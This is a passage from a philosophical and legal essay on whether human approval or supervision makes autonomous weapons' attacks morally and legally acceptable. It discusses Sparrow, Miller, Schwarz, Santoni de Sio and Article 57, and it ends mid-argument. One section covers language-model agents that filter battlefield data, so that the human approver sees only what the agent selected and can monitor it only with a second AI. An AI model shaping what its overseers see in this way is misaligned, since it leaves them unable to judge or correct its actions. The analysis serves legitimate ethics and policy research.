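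The objection that an autonomous weapon lacks the right reasons for killing also depends on whose reasons count. When someone fires a bullet, the reasons belong to the shooter, so nobody objects that the bullet lacks the right ones. Robert Sparrow met the same difficulty in *Robots and respect*, where he argued that killing by robot fails to respect the enemy's humanity. He conceded that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot does the killing, rather than the people who order it into action. A 2016 response, also titled *Robots and Respect*, went further and called the distinction between these weapons and widely accepted ones illusory.

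The right-reasons objection therefore holds against the machine itself only if the machine is enough of an agent to be the one who kills, but not enough of one to have reasons. A thin agent might fit that description. If the weapon is only the commander's means, however, the objection is to commanders who use it for bad reasons, which they can also do with artillery.

Motives also matter in practice because they help predict conduct. A soldier who spares civilians because their lives matter will probably spare them in situations the rules never mentioned. A racist soldier who spares them only to avoid punishment will stop once he thinks he can get away with it. A machine has no such hostility, but it may still fail to spare people in situations its rules don't cover. Testers can partly find out how it behaves in those situations.

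### The ability to refrain

Leveringhaus has his own argument for keeping a person at the point of attack. Soldiers ordered to fire have often chosen not to, but a weapon that has picked out its target will carry out its programming. If nobody is approving or supervising the attack, nobody can go back on the decision to kill, and Leveringhaus thinks something valuable is lost.

He raises three difficulties for this view himself. Enemy soldiers have no moral claim against being killed in combat, so refraining may seem to do them a favour they aren't owed. He agrees, and says this is why pity and mercy are good, since a killing can be permissible and still be better left undone. He also admits that the argument may come too late, because modern weapons already make it hard to change one's mind. But even a bomber pilot must push the button, and a supervisor can at least try to override the weapon.

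The third difficulty, which limits the argument most, is that other benefits can outweigh the loss of mercy, since the enemy has no right to it. Suppose that soldiers in a campaign would spare twenty enemies out of pity and kill ten civilians by mistake, while an autonomous weapon would spare nobody and kill four civilians. Leveringhaus's view allows the six civilian lives saved to count against the twenty acts of mercy, and perhaps outweigh them. He concludes that the value of refraining means replacing people requires a strong justification, which the defenders of these weapons must provide.

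The same freedom to disobey that lets a soldier refuse to shoot a frightened enemy also lets him shoot people nobody told him to shoot. Leveringhaus mentions, in a different context, the American sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. The best design would let a person refuse an attack but not initiate one, as when an approver can only accept or reject targets the weapon proposes.

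Requiring approval also makes mercy easier, because the weapon doesn't fire unless an officer approves the attack. An officer who feels a moment's pity and can't decide therefore spares the target, whereas a supervisor who feels the same pity has to stop the weapon before it fires.

### Agents that aren't individual people

The second premise is false if C is only the pursuit of goals. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues defended a minimal definition of agency that even bacteria can meet, since they move towards food and away from poisons. A missile meets it at least as well. But nobody thinks that meeting this definition qualifies a bacterium to make a decision to kill, so the first premise can't be about a capacity this simple.

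Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that most states and many other formal organisations are moral agents, meaning that we can reasonably expect them to fulfil duties and blame them when they don't. They gather information, reach decisions that may differ from the view of every member, carry them out, and revise their own rules after failures, all without being conscious or having feelings. If Erskine is right, moral agency doesn't require a human mind, so a rule that a moral agent must decide doesn't imply that a person must, and a targeting board might qualify.

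This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because organisations act through people, and Erskine says that those people remain responsible for their own parts. But the case does show that an air force could deliberate in her sense, with files, reviews and signatures, without any individual considering whether the building in the photograph was a school.

Erskine denies that current machines are moral agents. Even the Phalanx gun, in her view, has autonomy only "in a very weak sense". A moral agent would need *reflexive autonomy*, her term for the ability to evaluate and revise the aims its makers gave it and to act on reasons of its own. In this section's terms, that belongs to rich agency. She leaves open whether a machine could ever have it, but warns that such a machine might be no improvement, because it could choose to ignore the laws of war and, if it couldn't feel pain, might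 find them hard to understand.

Some people expect engineers to build at least some of the missing capacities. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, a robot that has to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes get it wrong, so its users will want it to understand blame and respond by improving. Such a robot could partly answer for its acts. Critics could still say that it had merely adjusted its settings, although a court has little more evidence when a soldier apologises and behaves better afterwards.

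Dai cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4, then a leading language model, scored in the range of graduate students on a standard test of moral development. The test measures what people write about imaginary dilemmas, so the score is poor evidence of moral understanding. But it does weaken one argument for the second premise. Purves and his colleagues also hold that a robot can't replicate moral judgement because such judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules. Language models learn from examples rather than from a list that someone wrote. One may still doubt that they make moral judgements, but not simply because their programmers failed to write down all of morality.

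The argument faces a problem whichever capacity is chosen as C. Machines may have C if it is undemanding. They very probably lack a demanding capacity, such as full moral understanding, but it is also harder to show that a tired officer with thirty seconds per target is exercising one.

### What the setting does to the operator

Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that the officer often doesn't meet the conditions for moral agency, which she takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Moral agents see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee what their acts might do, and reach decisions through their own process, without duress or undue influence. She thinks working inside an AI-enabled weapon system weakens each of these conditions, in three ways.

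The first is cognitive. People reason slowly and deliberately about hard or unfamiliar questions and automatically about routine ones. When they reason automatically, they ignore missing evidence, play down doubt and fit scraps of information into a familiar story. Fast computer systems encourage automatic reasoning, so an operator may come to treat a proposed killing as routine. Practice could help, but frequent software updates change how the system behaves, so the operator's sense of when to distrust it goes out of date.

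The second concerns knowledge. Schwarz describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the background, which its users could not have guessed from its answers. She compares such a system with a human commander whose orders seem to target people with darker skin unfairly. An operator who knows the commander's record and prejudices has some basis for objecting, but one who gets the same proposal from software may not know there is anything to object to.

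The third is time. The machine outpaces the operator and also creates a feeling of urgency, because each recommendation prompts the operator to act. Schwarz doubts that people can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires. She fears that they will lose the habit of making such decisions, much as pilots lose the habit of flying by hand.

Her argument rests mostly on general psychology and on how the technology works. It doesn't include measurements of operators' moral reasoning before and after they start using such systems, so the long-term loss she predicts is plausible but has little direct support. The short-term effects are better supported, including by the drone experiments in which most people deferred to a robot that answered at random.

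Erskine also describes how operators can stop seeing the decision as theirs. Her example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can find, track and shoot people by itself. Its makers now require an operator to type a password and then give the order to fire. An operator who regards the gun as the authority may type the password as if following an instruction. That operator still has every capacity in the table and is responsible for the shot, but has stopped using those capacities because the job no longer seems to need them.

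People may still be able to exercise moral understanding in war, but the third premise is about a particular job, and the same person could make it true in one post and false in another. An army that assigns someone to be an operator because of their moral understanding also gets a person who can be bored, frightened and tired.

### Agency spread across people and machines

Bode argues that agency in such systems is *distributed*, arising from how people and machines interact, so she objects to asking what each does as if the two were separate. For example, software might reduce 3,000 radio signals to thirty. An analyst who sees only those thirty labels one as a command post, a second program ranks it as urgent, and a colonel approves the strike. The deliberation was spread across the chain, and the colonel considered only what the earlier steps had passed on.

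Bode places each such practice on a spectrum from more room for human agency to more room for machine agency. She recommends that armed forces map their practices and then decide which ones trouble them. She suggests that software near the machine end may be acceptable if it sorts data but is more worrying if it nominates targets.

Bode's account challenges the third premise, because "a person in role R exercises C" assumes that C can be exercised within a single role. It challenges the second premise much less, because Bode draws on a tradition in which anything that takes part in a process counts as a kind of actor. This requires even less of an agent than List and Pettit's account does, and a machine can have this sort of agency without any moral understanding.

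Describing agency as distributed could also make it too easy for everyone involved to escape responsibility. It is still possible to ask what the colonel knew, and whether the colonel could have asked to see the other 2,970 signals. Bode herself wants people to remain able to exercise their agency, and she uses the spectrum to find out where they have lost that ability.

### When language-model agents prepare the decision

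Davidovic's paper, from April 2026, takes the problem further upstream. She considers what would happen if armed forces used AI agents built on large language models to combine battlefield data and manage operations. Such agents have four features that commanders would like:

- **Initiative.** An agent that is unsure about a target can send another drone to look, and it decides when to consult a person.
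- **Interpretation.** A commander can say that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks, and the agent will work out what evidence would help and search every sensor feed for it.
- **Goal-directedness.** Told to keep control of the air over a sector, it sets its own smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears.
- **Dynamic memory.** It may rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern once came before an ambush.

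Davidovic argues that the same features leave the person who approves the attack with too little to judge. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. For human judgement to count, it must be an important part of the explanation of why this target was struck.
2. Which target gets struck depends largely on how someone has gathered, selected and interpreted the data.
3. When a language-model agent does that work, it takes over the initiative and the interpretation.
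4. So a person who approves the result at the end comes too late.

She compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that a man like the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the suspect. To explain why an innocent man faced trial, we would point to what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

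Davidovic considers whether people could supply the missing judgement at other stages. Developers judge the agent when they build and test it, but it rewrites its plans so often that their intentions explain little about a particular strike. People could watch it work, but it makes too many choices for them to follow without a second AI to summarise what the first is doing. They would then be judging whether the agents were behaving properly rather than whether to attack the truck.

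The comparison with the prosecutor is persuasive about where the mistake came from. But the police officer in it is human, with every capacity of an agent, and the innocent man still goes on trial. The prosecutor had no way to find evidence that the police hadn't chosen. With her own investigator, she might have found the video, and her judgement would then explain why the man went free. Similarly, approval need not come too late if the officer approving an attack has access to raw sensor feeds that the agent did not select, and time to check them. That may be possible when the target is a parked truck, but it probably isn't when there are many moving targets, and in those cases Davidovic's conclusion looks right.

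The threat she describes also doesn't require a machine with moral understanding. Initiative and interpretation belong to the upper rows of the table, where thin agents already operate. A machine with no judgement of its own can displace a person's judgement by choosing what that person sees.

It is unclear how far armed forces have gone in this direction. Davidovic uses Anduril's Lattice, a program that merges data from thousands of sensors, to illustrate the job, but says there is no public evidence that it runs on language-model agents. But the American military's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She thinks some of these uses can't be justified in the foreseeable future, but that a ban is unrealistic. Instead she wants tougher testing, some parts of the software that language models are not allowed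 to interpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also wants governments to stop treating a final signature as their main safeguard where it can't work.

### The right agent in the wrong place

Suppose a colonel has every capacity in the table and has refused bad strikes before. She must approve or reject an attack on a truck in a valley, and she would refuse it if she knew what was happening. But because of jamming, her link can carry only a few words. Her screen shows a map symbol, the correct label "radar" and a confidence of 97%.

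Four children have climbed onto a military truck to play. A drone circling 300 metres above has a clear picture of them. Its software can pursue a goal and compare ways of reaching it, and it breaks off an attack if it recognises anything on a list. The list includes ambulances and aid lorries, but nobody thought to add children playing on a military vehicle.

The drone's picture has to reach someone who can see why it matters, or the people who wrote the list have to have anticipated what it shows. They can add children to the list tonight, but tomorrow the picture may show something else they left out, such as a driver waving a white shirt. A wiser colonel, another hour with the same screen or a sharper camera would not solve this problem.

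The colonel could also refuse every attack for which she has only a label. That would save the children without anyone having considered them.

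## Whether approval or supervision makes killing morally acceptable

Suppose a colonel approves an autonomous weapon's attack on a truck, and the attack kills children. People could object that nobody can fairly be blamed, that nobody considered the children before killing them, or that a better arrangement would have saved them. Each objection implies a moral standard for the human role, and a role can meet one while failing another.

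### Someone to answer for the deaths

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the AI calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to try here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

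1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned the army of the risk or if the machine has learned to make choices they couldn't predict.
3. The commander can't, because the commander's orders didn't determine what the machine chose.
4. The machine can't, because people can't punish something that doesn't suffer.
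5. Nobody else is left.
6. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow's first premise is about respect. He thinks an army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear the blame.

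The usual reply is that whoever knowingly took the risk is to blame. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who use a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility. Sparrow had anticipated this reply and considered a comparison with long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will miss and answers for the results. But he thinks the comparison fits "smart" weapons poorly, because armies buy them to hit the right targets more reliably. The more a machine really chooses its own targets, he says, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

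For today's weapons, the reply seems right. Sparrow himself says that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. An officer who uses a weapon that is right 999 times in 1,000 is still responsible for accepting the risk of an error. But being responsible for taking a risk is less than being responsible for choosing to kill particular people. If the risk was reasonable, the relatives of those killed learn only that someone took a reasonable risk. That already happens with artillery. It becomes a special problem only if the machine is enough of an agent for its own choice to intervene between the officer's decision and the deaths.

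Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, offer another solution, in which a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Punishing that person would be less unfair because they agreed to it. The relatives would learn who is responsible but not why the machine attacked, since that person may know nothing about the reasons.

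Blame for an attack can therefore be separate from the ability to explain it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms, divides the responsibility gap into four gaps, and approval and supervision differ in how well they address each one.

| Gap | What is missing | Could approval fill it? | Could supervision fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | Yes, if the officer was able to judge the attack | Yes, if the supervisor had time to stop it |
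| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision | Yes, if the officer knew more than the machine's label | Rarely, because letting an attack continue requires no reason |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens | Only if the armed force publishes one | Only if the armed force publishes one |
| Active responsibility | Someone aware, able and motivated to prevent the harm | Yes, given time and information | Yes, but only for the attacks the supervisor can review |

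Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval avoids his problem for a while. He expects armies to drop the requirement, because battles are getting faster and enemies will attack the radio links that approval depends on. He also thinks a version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may fire at an icon that an AI has wrongly marked as hostile, and it is unclear how far the pilot is then to blame.

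### Considering each person killed

The argument from dignity is about what an attacker owes the person being killed:

1. An attacker respects the people they kill only if somebody has considered whether to kill each of them.
2. A machine can't consider this, because it can't understand what killing takes away.
3. Therefore a person must judge each human target before the weapon attacks.

*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, starts from the claim that almost everyone finds the idea of machines deciding to kill abhorrent. It proposes a "Principle of Human Control" that need not follow from existing law or philosophy. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do.

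However, the first premise implies that much of ordinary war is wrong too. Gunners who shell a trench consider the position and perhaps how many soldiers are in it, but not each soldier. A defender of the argument could condemn artillery as well, which few armies would accept, or say that a general judgement about the trench is enough. In that case, the limits set in advance that Wood defends would also be enough. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, though he thinks they are strong enough to support a ban.

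It seems easier to defend the more modest claim that considering a person before killing them is valuable, and that the excuse for not doing so gets weaker as the time available grows. Gunners under fire can't study each enemy soldier, but an officer with a photograph and half an hour has time to study the person in it. Not bothering to look shows contempt for that person.

A hurried approval does badly even by this standard. If Abraham's sources were right about the twenty-second checks, the approvals satisfied a procedure, but nobody considered whether to kill the men Lavender had marked. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns more generally against making killing systematic, and notes that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. People carried out those killings, so including a person in a system is clearly not enough to ensure that its victims are treated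 with respect.

On the dignity argument, supervision is usually worse than approval when several attacks start at once. The argument doesn't apply when a ship's gun shoots down an uncrewed missile, since nobody is aboard to respect, but it does apply to a crewed aircraft, even if the crew is attacking the ship.

### Fewer wrongful deaths

The outcomes standard ranks the human roles by how many people each would wrongly kill:

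1. If two arrangements achieve the same military purpose, an army should use the one that causes fewer wrongful deaths.
2. In some kinds of attack, a machine with little or no human involvement will cause fewer.
3. Therefore an army should reduce the human role in those attacks.

The research organisation CNA (2018) similarly recommended that the Geneva talks focus less on processes such as human control and more on preventing inadvertent attacks. The retired US Air Force general David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed weapons could make the use of force more ethical. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a child who walks into a building after an attacker has launched a missile at it. With an ordinary missile, people would call the child's death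 terrible but perhaps not immoral. A missile that detected the child and turned away would be better for everyone, even though no person made that decision.

Refusing to use such a missile would also be a moral choice. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that commanders don't stay innocent by choosing a slower, less accurate human process when a tightly constrained AI system could spare civilians. It would be perverse to let more civilians die so that someone could be held responsible for each death.

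The second premise is the weakest part of the argument, because a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks a day and 5% of them are wrongful. If a machine cuts the rate to 2% but makes attacks so easy that the army carries out 400 a day, wrongful attacks rise from five to eight a day.

What counts as wrongful also matters. Devitt retells a story from Scharre's time in Afghanistan, when a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her. A weapon programmed to kill might have been able to kill her legally. If so, a study that counted only unlawful deaths would show no difference between sparing her and killing her.

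Good evidence would compare approval, supervision and full autonomy against the same mix of targets, giving people and machines the same information. Armed forces could begin with recorded encounters, then run the software during real operations without letting it fire and note what it would have attacked. Independent investigators would have to find out who was at each site. If 2% of attacks were wrongful under one arrangement and 1% under another, a study would need about 2,300 attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a study that large might miss a rare software fault that affected every weapon of the same type on the same day.

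Nobody has published a comparison like this for weapons in combat. Until somebody does, the outcomes argument is a good reason to run the tests, and it supports adding machine safeguards more strongly than removing people.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat the people and the machine as one system and ask what would keep it under human control. They derive two necessary conditions by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, in which people control an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own.

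*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons, and would still do so if the facts were different. If there had been children at the target, the system would have detected them and the attack would not have gone ahead. If there had been none, it would not have reported any. One good result doesn't prove tracking, because a system can get the right answer for the wrong reason, as one program did when it told wolves from dogs by the snow in the photos.

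*Tracing* means that responsibility for the outcome leads back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understood both what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them to account for it. This doesn't have to be the person at the screen. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but was responsible earlier, when choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. A log of the attack isn't enough for tracing because, as Filler points out, a log can show how a system reached its output, but accountability requires a person who answers for the consequences.

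The two conditions can favour a supervised attack over an approved one:

| | The colonel approves an attack on the truck after seeing only "radar, 97%" | A ship's gun fires at a missile over empty sea while an officer supervises |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking** | Fails, because she would approve whether or not children were on the truck | Met, if the gun or the officer would reliably hold fire for a friendly aircraft |
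| **Tracing** | Leads to the colonel if she knew the screen couldn't show civilians, or to whoever gave her that screen without telling her | Leads to the commander who switched on the automatic mode, if the commander knew what the gun can mistake for a missile |

If the colonel had the drone's picture and time to study it, her approval would meet both conditions. The ship's gun might not meet them if the ship sailed under an airline route. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado failed the tracking condition, because its criteria were broad enough to count a friendly jet as a missile. The tracing condition then depends on the people who set the criteria and designed the training, rather than the crew. If none of them understood how easily the system could make this mistake, the tracing condition fails too, and nobody had meaningful control.

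Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable tracking must be, but they give no figure. They also don't specify in their definition whose reasons count, and they accept that a system could be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. Tracking helps with the outcomes standard and tracing helps with responsibility. But a system could meet both conditions without anyone having considered the particular people it killed, which would not satisfy someone who insists on the dignity argument.

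### Miller's case for some supervised weapons

Miller holds that only people can follow a moral principle because it is moral. Programmers can give a machine a substitute rule, such as shooting only at armed figures in light blue uniforms who aren't close to anyone else. He doubts such rules will ever match a good commander's judgement. The laws of war are also much less precise than the rules of chess. For example, whether an attack on a building causes excessive harm depends partly on how much is at stake in the battle.

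He therefore wants morally responsible people to control weapons, with jobs and equipment that let them use their judgement. He would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons because nobody can intervene after activation, which he considers inconsistent with meaningful human control. He also finds it very hard to see why anyone would leave out an override they could include. One obvious reason is that if a weapon must stop whenever its link fails, an enemy can easily disable it by jamming.

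Miller doesn't think unpredictability alone rules out a weapon, even one that learns. He thinks the risk may be acceptable if the weapon can't learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates where no civilians remain. He also considers the stakes, suggesting that Ukraine's fight for survival might justify a small autonomous weapon but that nothing would justify a nuclear-armed one. Leaders who ignore the precautionary principle and use a poorly understood weapon despite the risks are responsible for the harm it causes.

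His rules for supervised weapons are restrictive:

- If a weapon that needs approval would do the job, the army must use that instead.
- Supervised weapons are for war, never for ordinary law enforcement.
- People must decide beforehand what kinds of target the weapon may attack.
- An operator must be able to shut the weapon down or take over by hand, and shutting it down must leave the force no worse off than if it had never switched the weapon to automatic.
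- The weapon must pause before attacking. In a policy note from April 2025, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller explains that this allows an override if new information arrives about the target.

Within these limits he describes three situations:

| Situation | What people can do | Miller's view |
|---|---|---|
| There is time to judge every attack | The analyst, commander and operator can each make an informed, reasonably reliable decision about whether to override | Acceptable in principle |
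| Many attackers arrive together, as when a squadron of crewed aircraft attacks a ship with no civilians nearby | Decide whether to start or stop the whole defence, but not judge each attacker | Possibly justified, since nobody owes each attacker a separate judgement |
| One attacker leaves no time, such as a suicide bomber about to devastate a city | Physically stop the weapon, but not make an informed decision in time | Possibly justified if failing to fire could mean massive civilian deaths |

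Miller calls the mass attack and the suicide bomber moral dilemmas and says the right answer may vary. The bomber is the harder case because nearby civilians will probably suffer significant harm, and somebody ought to make an informed judgement but can't. He supposes that the weapon has probably picked the wrong target, but the possible loss of life is so great that firing might still be justified.

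Collective responsibility explains how these attacks could still be human acts when no operator has chosen the targets. In Miller's simpler case, a soldier reports a man planting a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing, because they acted together towards a shared end. With a supervised weapon, the commanders jointly decide what it may attack and when to use it, so they are jointly responsible for the results. The machine isn't a participant in the joint action, because it has no moral ends to share.

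Miller argues that armed forces can close responsibility gaps by redesigning jobs. A navy, for example, could make certain commanders responsible for planning for mass attacks and deciding when to use automatic fire. Those commanders would then have a new duty and would have to answer for failing in it. Miller would give commanders more of the blame than their subordinates, and thinks a whole unit might bear criminal liability.

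This is a good answer to Sparrow as long as people can do the jobs they are given. A navy can write "must prevent wrongful attacks" into an officer's job description, but the officer may still not have enough time to prevent one. Sharing responsibility also works only if each person's part is clear.

### Miller's conditions at combat speed

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that involving a person guarantees little if the system works far faster than a person can. The paper is about control in general, but Miller's three situations show where the problem arises.

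Miller wants an analyst, a commander and an operator all to have enough time. In the invented example, the missile arrives in 43 seconds and a supervisor needs 22 seconds for one review. If all three people needed 22 seconds and worked one after another, they would take 66 seconds, which is too long even for a single missile, but they could finish in time by working simultaneously. Close-in guns that take around six seconds from detection to engagement don't leave time for even one proper review, and a useful pause would use up most of those six seconds.

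A drone circling over parked trucks leaves a supervisor plenty of time to judge each attack. With that much time, however, an officer could usually approve each attack, and Miller's own rule requires the army to use approval if it would work. Few weapons would therefore qualify for supervision on the grounds that there is time to judge every attack. The exceptions would be cases where a person can barely review the attack in time, and requiring approval is too dangerous because the weapon would hold fire if that person froze.

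The mass attack is more realistic. If a ship detects aircraft 150 km away flying at 250 metres per second, they will arrive in ten minutes. That is enough time to decide whether an attack is under way and whether to switch on the automatic defence. The crew would have time to make one such decision for all six missiles, but not a separate decision for each.

The harder condition to meet is knowing that no civilians are present. The captain of the Vincennes had a few minutes to judge a single aircraft, and he still shot down an airliner. The defence could also hit allied aircraft, as Miller acknowledges. A supervisor who notices one among the attackers may have to switch off the whole defence to save it, unless the system allows an override for a single target.

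When a single attacker leaves no time to assess the situation, supervision adds almost nothing. The supervisor can intervene but has no good basis for deciding whether to, so the weapon is morally very close to the out-of-the-loop weapons that Miller would ban. Miller could reply that the commanders considered the situation in advance and accepted responsibility for it, but commanders can do the same for a weapon that nobody can recall, provided they limit its targets, area and time tightly enough.

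An override is still useful for a weapon that attacks repeatedly, because the operator can stop it after its first mistake. This supports preferring supervised weapons in most circumstances, but it doesn't support a complete ban on unsupervised ones, especially when the target is an uncrewed missile over empty sea and the weapon can fire only once.

### Blame for what nobody could change, and moral injury

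Badly designed roles can harm the people who fill them. A supervisor with six seconds to intervene may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that began with the designers. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a weapon acting at machine speed may also give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. That is a reason not to blame the commander for failing to stop the attack, but it does not excuse sending a weapon that the commander knew would give no warning.

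Senior leaders may be tempted to distance themselves from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls "agency laundering". Filler describes a similar practice, the "moral car wash", in which leaders claim that they lacked knowledge or control and the blame shifts to their subordinates. He insists that responsibility stays with command, as in the US Navy, where a captain is still responsible if her ship negligently collides with another while she is asleep.

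Operators may also blame themselves. *Moral injury* is the damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It differs from post-traumatic stress disorder, which mostly involves fear, although the two can overlap. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury because fewer soldiers would have to kill. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander argues that operators may feel responsible for what their machines do.

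Alexander borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people shouldn't blame him, but they would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. A supervisor whose weapon kills a family may feel the same way as the driver, even if there was no time to stop the weapon. Soldiers can also become attached to machines. Bomb-disposal crews in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, and sometimes held something like a funeral when one was destroyed.

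The evidence about killing through machines comes from drone crews. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between pilots of remotely piloted and crewed aircraft, while Alexander cites other research that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. So distance doesn't reliably protect crews' mental health. But drone crews choose their targets and fire the missiles themselves, often after watching someone for a long time. A person supervising an autonomous weapon might feel less guilt because the machine acted, or more because they had no chance to prevent the killing. Nobody has measured this in operators of autonomous weapons.

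Approving attacks and supervising them could harm the people who do these jobs in different ways. An approver may later learn that they authorised a wrongful killing without looking properly, while a supervisor may feel that they stood by and let it happen. Scharre thinks somebody should bear the moral burden of war. If so, armies owe that person enough time, information and authority to affect what happens. Otherwise the person is left with the guilt without having been able to exercise the judgement that was supposed to justify it.

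### A wrong decision on an Afghan mountain

Someone well placed to judge an attack can still judge it wrongly. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following them and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

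Ramos still opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks soldiers can use context and behaviour to work out which, while AI only compares inputs with patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean or high altitude. Even there, identification can go badly wrong, as it did for the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries.

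His own case is stronger evidence for human responsibility than for human accuracy. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, so the wounded men knew who had decided and could ask why. But his judgement did not protect them, even though he had experienced soldiers, air support and several reports that agreed. The reports may have been less independent than they seemed, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see movement as hostile.

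Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions. Software could go further and block a shot at any position where its data showed friendly troops, while a person would still have to approve each attack. This could have saved the two Rangers if they had been carrying working position trackers, but it would not have protected an Afghan shepherd, who would not have had a tracker.

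## What the law requires of the human role

International humanitarian law has no general rule that a person must approve or supervise an autonomous weapon's attacks. But it gives people duties before and during every attack, and sometimes they can't perform those duties unless someone approves or supervises what the weapon does. Lawyers disagree mainly about how often this happens.

### Duties before and during an attack

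The fullest list of these duties is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law. Article 57 gives three duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack":

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
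- They must not launch an attack that they should expect to cause excessive civilian harm.

Governments usually take "feasible" to mean what is practicable at the time, considering military as well as humanitarian needs.

An officer who approves an attack clearly decides upon it, and so does a commander who launches a Harpy to hunt for radars. A supervisor who studies an attack and lets it continue has arguably decided upon it too, but a supervisor who never looked at the attack has not. Rank has also caused disagreement. When Switzerland joined the treaty in 1982, it declared that these duties bound only officers who commanded a battalion or larger unit. On that reading, which Switzerland abandoned in 2005, the operator of a single gun would not have had these duties.

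Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty fits a supervisor better, although the treaty doesn't specify who has it. The United Kingdom declared in 1998 that the duty covers only people who have the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. A Patriot operator who can abort a missile in flight has both, but the supervisor of a gun that fires six seconds after detecting a target has the authority with hardly any practical possibility of using it.

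It is less clear what the duty to cancel an attack requires when nobody is watching. Suppose a drone's camera shows children climbing onto a truck, but the drone has no link to its operator. On a narrow reading, nobody has breached the duty because the children's presence never became apparent to any person, just as gunners don't breach it when they can't call back a shell. On a broader reading, attackers may not deliberately keep themselves from learning such facts.

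The broader reading seems better because it fits the duty to take precautions in choosing weapons. If a commander can send the same drone with or without a video link, and the link brings no military disadvantage, a commander who leaves it out fails to take a feasible precaution. But if the link would reveal the unit's position to the enemy, using it may not be feasible. Existing law can therefore require supervision in some situations and not in others.

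### Does proportionality need a person at the time?

The American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made the best-known case against a required loop position in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). In outline, they argue:

1. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit. A weapon isn't in either class just because it is autonomous.
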